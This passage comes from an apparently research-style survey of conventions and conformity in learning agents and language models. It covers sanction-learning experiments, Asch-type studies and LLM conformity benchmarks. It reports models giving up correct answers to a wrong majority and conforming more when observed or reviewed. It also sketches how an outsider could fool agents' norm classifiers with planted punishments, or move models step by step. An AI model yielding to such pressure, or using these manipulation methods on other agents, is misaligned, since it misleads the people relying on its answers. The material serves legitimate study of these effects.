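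The agents started untrained and had no convention to defend. Even so, the experiment shows how an outsider could get around partner choice. Agents could keep their distance from one another, but a marked agent couldn't get rid of its mark by changing partners, and any agent it met could profit from punishing it. A trading platform could do the same by flagging every supplier that uses A and paying any agent that penalises one. The suppliers would then have to avoid everyone who wanted the payment, including other A users. If the agents had already learned to enforce the platform's other rules, they might learn to enforce this one faster.

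### Learning from sanctions what a group approves

Köster and colleagues gave their agents the rule, but in Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, the agents had to infer it from who punished what. Every agent had access to a record of every opportunity one agent had to punish another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Each agent used this record to train a classifier to predict whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. Agents received a small reward for punishing behaviour that their classifier labelled as disapproved, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

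In one of the two test games, agents replanted berries in three colours. Berries of a given colour grew faster the more of them there were, so everyone gained from agreeing on one colour. Half the agents preferred red and half green. With the classifier, the most common colour made up more than 50 percent of the berries on average, and agents earned more than agents without it. Agents that planted a different colour, or that ate without planting, were more likely to be punished.

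Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early and punish those who didn't plant, the others learned to approve of blue and helped to enforce it. These runs began without an established convention, so they show that sanctions can establish a convention nobody wants, but not that an outsider can replace an existing one.

The same process can also keep an established convention in place. In the format game under random matching, suppose each A user fines any partner that uses B 5 points and nobody fines A. An agent then gains by switching to B only if more than two-thirds of its partners use B, compared with half without fines. This calculation ignores the points that A users lose by punishing. With partner choice, they could avoid that loss by refusing to deal with B users.

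An outsider could also exploit a weakness in the design. The record shows who punished whom, but the classifier learns only from the situation and whether punishment followed, so an outsider's punishments count as much as a member's. A member that sees an outsider punish A users may conclude that the group disapproves of A and start punishing A users too. The group would then enforce B without the outsider's help.

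Occasional punishment wouldn't be enough, because the classifier counts every missed chance to punish as approval. It labels a behaviour as disapproved only if it predicts punishment at least half of the time. If members never punish A, outsiders have to account for about half of all chances to punish A users, and use every one. If members already punish A users 20 percent of the time for other reasons, such as competition for berries, outsiders need only about 38 percent of the chances. A few outsiders could reach that share by staying close to A users. An agent that ignored missed chances to punish would be much easier to mislead.

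Agents that avoided outsiders would escape their punishments, which worked only at short range, but would still be exposed to the public record. When Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn only from sanctions they had observed themselves, the agents did better than those without a classifier but worse than those with the full record. In that setup, an A user that avoided outsiders would also avoid learning from them. Another safeguard would be to keep the public record but give less weight to punishments by non-members.

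Vinitsky and colleagues also stopped training the classifiers after a fixed time, because the agents' earnings fell again if training continued. An outsider that arrived later could no longer change what the agents believed the group approved, though it could still change their behaviour by punishing them. Stopping the training also prevented the group from updating its beliefs after a useful reform.

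People can also learn rules of punishment from those around them, as the title of *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* indicates. An outsider who punishes in public may therefore influence people as well as learning agents, especially if they think the outsider belongs to the group.

### Imposed rules and language-model agents

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, language-model agents could sanction other members of their institution and could escape sanctions by choosing another institution. No outside authority imposed a rule against an established practice.

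Researchers could test an imposed rule on language models by letting the agents settle on format A and then ordering them to use B. The order could appear in every agent's instructions, which would make it unavoidable, or come only from the buyer's agents, which would make it avoidable. A third version could offer all agents a reward for reporting A users, which would show whether partners protect one another or collect the reward.

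Researchers should run each version once with agents able to move to a platform without the rule and once with agents unable to move. They should also vary whether agents can tell if a sanction came from a member or from the authority. If agents punish A users more often when they can't tell the source, they are probably mistaking the authority's sanctions for the group's own.

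## Conformity: what makes an individual agent follow or hold out

An agent that uses convention A and trades only with other A users gets every match it wants, but it may still switch to B if it sees that most other agents use B. People also change what they do or say to agree with others. Psychologists call this conformity and have mostly studied it where agreeing brings no reward.

### Evidence, approval and payoff

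In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, separated two sources of conformity. Under informational influence, people accept what others say as evidence about the world. Under normative influence, they try to meet others' expectations, for example to be liked or to avoid ridicule. Agents in the format game have a third reason to follow others, because a match pays:

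| Reason to use B | What the agent hopes to gain | When the reason disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | A match | Its partners use A |
| Evidence | A better guess about which format will work | It has better information of its own |
| Approval | Acceptance by others | Nobody can see its choice |

Partner choice removes only the payoff reason to conform. Evidence and approval can still influence an agent through anything it sees, such as a public record of all trades. An A user with A partners loses 5 points per meeting if it switches alone, so approval would have to be worth more than that to make it switch. If it can change partners at the same time, the approval only has to be worth more than what it loses by searching for new ones.

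Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students to match a line with one of three others, which was an easy task. Each student judged 36 sets of lines, and on 24 of them three other participants appeared to agree on a wrong answer. In the anonymous conditions, students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, and lights showed them the others' supposed answers.

| Condition | Average errors out of 24 |
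|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Anonymous, after writing their own answer on an erasable pad | 3.9 |
| Anonymous, after writing it on a signed sheet | 1.4 |

Anonymity reduced errors by only about a sixth, which suggests that students largely treated the others' answers as evidence. The effect of being seen may be larger, because some students did not realise their answers were anonymous.

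The prize doubled the errors, even though each error made the group less likely to win. Seven of the 15 students in this condition said they felt obligated to the others. An operator that tells its agents they are a team may therefore make them more likely to follow one another, even if their choices are hidden. Writing down an answer first reduced errors, so agents may hold out better if they record their own choice before seeing anyone else's.

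### One ally against a majority

Deutsch and Gerard had adapted their task from the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes a version in which 123 male students each joined a group of seven to nine others who were working with the experimenter. Everyone called out which of three lines matched a standard line, and the student answered next to last. In 12 of 18 rounds, the others all chose the same wrong line, which differed from the standard by 3/4 to 1 3/4 inches. Students who judged the lines alone were right more than 99 percent of the time.

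Human participants facing a unanimous majority gave the wrong answer in about 32 percent of these rounds, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which reports a similar test on language models. With a single ally who gave the right answer, the rate fell to 5.5 percent. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), conformity reached its full effect with three opponents. The primer gives error rates from Asch's 1951 report of 2.8 percent against one opponent, 12.8 percent against two and 33.3 percent against three.

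Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, describes a line-judging experiment in which a dissenter reduced conformity despite wearing thick glasses and complaining of not seeing the lines well. Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions* reports that later repetitions of Asch's experiment found less conformity in North America after the 1950s and differences between cultures, but considerable conformity everywhere.

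An agent that uses A and can keep one partner who also uses A never faces a unanimous majority. Without partner choice, it could face one even where outsiders are rare, if they all approach it. But an ally helps less in the format game than in Asch's experiment. If four of an agent's five partners use B, the one ally may help it withstand disapproval or trust its own information, but the agent still earns less with A than it would with B. To keep using A without losing income, it also has to drop or refuse most of the B users.

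### Following without agreeing

Deutsch and Gerard point out that people can express agreement with others without believing what they say. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when social pressure leads people to publicly support something they privately reject. A practice can then look secure even though many of its followers would abandon it if others did. In a test of format A, the number of B users may therefore overstate the outsider's success.

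A researcher can check this by removing the outsiders and seeing whether the population returns to A. The result depends on when they leave. Suppose 30 percent of a randomly mixing population are outsiders committed to B. While they are present, B becomes the better choice once 29 percent of the learners use it, because the outsiders make up the rest of the majority. After they leave, B is the better choice only if more than half of the learners use it. The population should therefore go back to A if the outsiders leave when 40 percent of the learners have switched, but B should spread without them if they leave at 60 percent.

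Agents may keep using B without having accepted it. Once everyone uses B, an agent that returns to A alone loses its matches, even if every agent would prefer A. To test for acceptance, the researcher can pair each agent in private with a test partner that accepts both formats, so that either choice earns 5 points. An agent that chooses A was following B only outwardly, while one that chooses B has accepted the new convention or at least made it a habit.

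People can keep following a group's judgment after they leave the group. OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming* explains that people who follow others as a source of information normally change their own opinion as well. A classic example is the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's 1935 study, which the encyclopedia entry *Social Influence* summarises. In a dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. People who watched it in groups gradually came to agree on how far it had moved, and they kept to the group's answer when later tested alone. The study involved no outsider, and the groups had no earlier convention to return to.

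Language-model agents may also have no memory of an earlier convention. An agent that remembers only its last five meetings has no record of convention A after five meetings that used only convention B. If it later returns to A, the underlying model probably has a bias toward A.

### Learning agents with other preferences

Agents can also follow a convention they like less simply because it earns them more reward. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) showed this with 24 reinforcement learners that harvested berries in up to five colours. Berries ripened faster the more plants shared their colour, so everyone could harvest more if the whole field had one colour. Each agent earned 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. Agents could replant unripe berries in a different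 colour and knock one another out of the game for 200 steps.

In one condition, every episode began with an all-yellow field, and the agents were split evenly among four favourite colours. They learned to leave the field yellow and harvested the maximum. Even when all 24 agents preferred red, they did not turn the field red. The yellow convention was already in place on the field, but the agents began untrained. Resetting the field to yellow each episode also undid any progress towards red. The result shows that agents can keep a convention that none of them prefers, but it may exaggerate how hard such a convention is to change.

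A minority could set the convention when all five colours started out equally common. Eleven agents preferred red, and the other 13 were divided among three colours. Each group planted its own colour at first, but over a long period of training, the agents that preferred blue learned to plant red, followed by those that preferred yellow. In another experiment, eight agents could win against 16 that preferred a different colour if the eight's favourite berry was worth enough to them. An outsider might therefore achieve more by making B very valuable to a few agents than by making it slightly better for all.

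The experiments did not include committed outsiders or partner choice, but agents could exclude others by knocking them out. When Köster and colleagues removed this ability, the population came closer to a single colour. Exclusion had the opposite effect in the experiment by Riedl and colleagues, where people used it against partners who made little effort.

The agents also changed conventions slowly. In a variant where the mix of preferences changed every episode, they did not learn to adjust the colour to the agents present. Researchers who remove an outsider from a population of such learners should therefore wait a long time before concluding that A will not return.

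### Conformity tests on language models

The usual test of conformity shows one language model a question along with answers supposedly given by others, and measures how the model responds. The setting has no convention, partner choice or payoffs for matching.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced a widely cited version called BenchForm. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language, which a model answers first alone and then after six other agents. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the largest models in five families lost between 10 and 40 percent of the questions they had answered correctly alone:

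| Model | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 24% |
| Qwen2 72B | 29% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40% |

A smaller model, Qwen2 7B, lost 95 percent. These figures count every answer that became wrong, even if it didn't match the answer the others gave, so they may include some random changes.

The six agents had more influence if they had been reliable before. After they gave correct answers for five rounds, the average loss rose from 23.5 to 31.3 percent. Models could also learn to distrust the group. When the six had been wrong for five rounds and then gave the correct answer, models lost 47 percent of the questions they could answer alone. An outsider that has long been a dependable trading partner may therefore find it easier to spread format B.

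A smaller majority usually had less influence. For Llama 3 70B, the loss in the distrust condition fell from 70 to 33 percent when three agents agreed instead of six. But a single dissenter made Qwen2 72B more likely to follow the others after they had earned its trust, raising its loss from about 30 to 40 percent.

Weng and colleagues tried two remedies for conformity. Instructions encouraging independent thinking helped both models they tested. Asking the model to double-check its answer cut Llama 3 70B's loss in the trust condition from 44 to 23 percent but raised Qwen2 72B's from 31 to 45 percent, because Qwen2 often dropped its own answer after reflection and joined the majority.

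The researchers also asked these two models to explain cases where they had followed the others. Llama 3 70B's explanations mentioned the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B's in only 7 of 260. A language model's explanation is therefore a poor substitute for removing the outsider and observing what the agent does.

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer, and counted only switches to that answer. On average, models switched in 13.3 percent of cases. They switched more often if the peers carried the same group label as the model, and less often if the label differed, even when the groups were just called Blue and Green. An ally who gave the correct answer did not help as reliably as in Asch's experiment:

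| Ally | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| From the model's own group | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| From the other group | 21.4% | 8.3% |

When an agent using convention A keeps one A partner and can recognise the outsiders pressing it to use B, its position corresponds to the condition with a 5.2 percent conformity rate. If the outsiders pass as members of its group and its remaining A partner looks like a stranger, its position corresponds to the condition with a 21.4 percent rate. Group labels can therefore protect a convention, but only if outsiders can't copy them. Asking models to reason before answering halved the basic conformity rate to 6.7 percent and removed most of the effect of labels.

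Tests with correct answers reveal little about conforming to gain approval, or about choices like that between A and B, where neither option is wrong. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) asked models to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a preference for one fruit and reported that others favoured the alternative. Four of six models conformed more when the ballot was named than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 conformed almost equally under both ballots, but much more if the vote would count in its performance review.

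Most of the models also conformed more if they would keep working with the same people. Long partnerships may therefore strengthen whichever convention an agent's partners use, A or B. The models responded to sentences about approval in a prompt, which doesn't show that they want approval as people do.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) provides the most useful evidence on current models. It tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. Each model first filled a gap in ten sentences 100 times to show which words it used by itself. It then chose between words 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten others had all picked the word it chose less often.

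| Word that ten others picked, paired with the model's favourite | Average increase in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used itself | 49 points |
| A new word with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| A new word with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| A new word with a different meaning | 0 points |

One other participant moved the model 22 points towards a word it already used, and going from five to ten participants made little difference. With ten participants, the shift towards such words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

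Choosing between two equally good formats is more like the first row than like answering a question with one correct answer, so agents that rarely give up a correct answer may still be easy to move from A to B. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that several small, plausible steps could lead a model to an answer it would reject if asked to adopt it at once, but they did not test this.

### From one agent's score to a population

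A conformity score from one test may not even carry over to another. Llama 3.1 70B lost only 9 percent of its correct answers to a wrong majority in BenchForm, but always followed the others in the named fruit vote. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 percent in BenchForm and showed no tendency to conform in the vote. (Bito and colleagues used a compressed version of the 70B model, which may explain part of the difference.)

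Even a perfectly reliable score would not be enough to predict what a population does. Consider three kinds of agent that all switch to B whenever their last five partners used it. An Asch-style test with five unanimous peers would give all three a conformity rate of 100 percent. They differ only in how they respond when their partners disagree, and the equation used earlier for memory length gives very different results for large, randomly mixing populations:

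| Rule for using B | Outsiders needed before at least half of the other agents use B |
|---|---|
| The last partner used B | Any share above 0% |
| At least three of the last five partners used B | 17% |
| All of the last five partners used B | 74% |

Researchers therefore need to know how an agent responds to every mix of A and B. Bito and colleagues cite an experiment by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert in which language models became much more likely to change their opinion once disagreement among their peers passed a threshold. The threshold differed greatly between models, and researchers cannot find it by testing a model only against a unanimous majority.

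The agent's own past choices also matter, because agents that show no bias without memories can still form a biased group, as in the experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues. With two formats and five remembered meetings, an agent can have 32 histories of its partners' choices, or 1,024 if it also remembers its own. Collecting 100 answers for each of the 1,024 histories takes about 102,000 answers, which is feasible for a small model but may be expensive for a leading one.

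Whether a change lasts also matters. If an agent had a 13 percent chance of switching at each meeting with outsiders and never switched back, it would have a 75 percent chance of using B after ten meetings. If it decided afresh each time, the chance would stay at 13 percent. The 13.3 percent average that Soffer and colleagues found doesn't show which is the case, because it is a share of questions, not a chance per meeting. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who started with the harder task, judging lines from memory, made more errors over both tasks than those who started with the lines in view (5.7 against 4.1). Deutsch and Gerard suggest that giving in once made it easier to give in again.

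*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that conformity may change when agents have real stakes, incomplete information and competing goals. Partner choice also lets agents influence which choices they see. An agent that conforms easily may keep using A if it leaves B users after one mismatch, while a more stubborn agent that stays with them may eventually switch to B. For each history, researchers should therefore ask the agent which format it will use next and whether it will keep its current partner.
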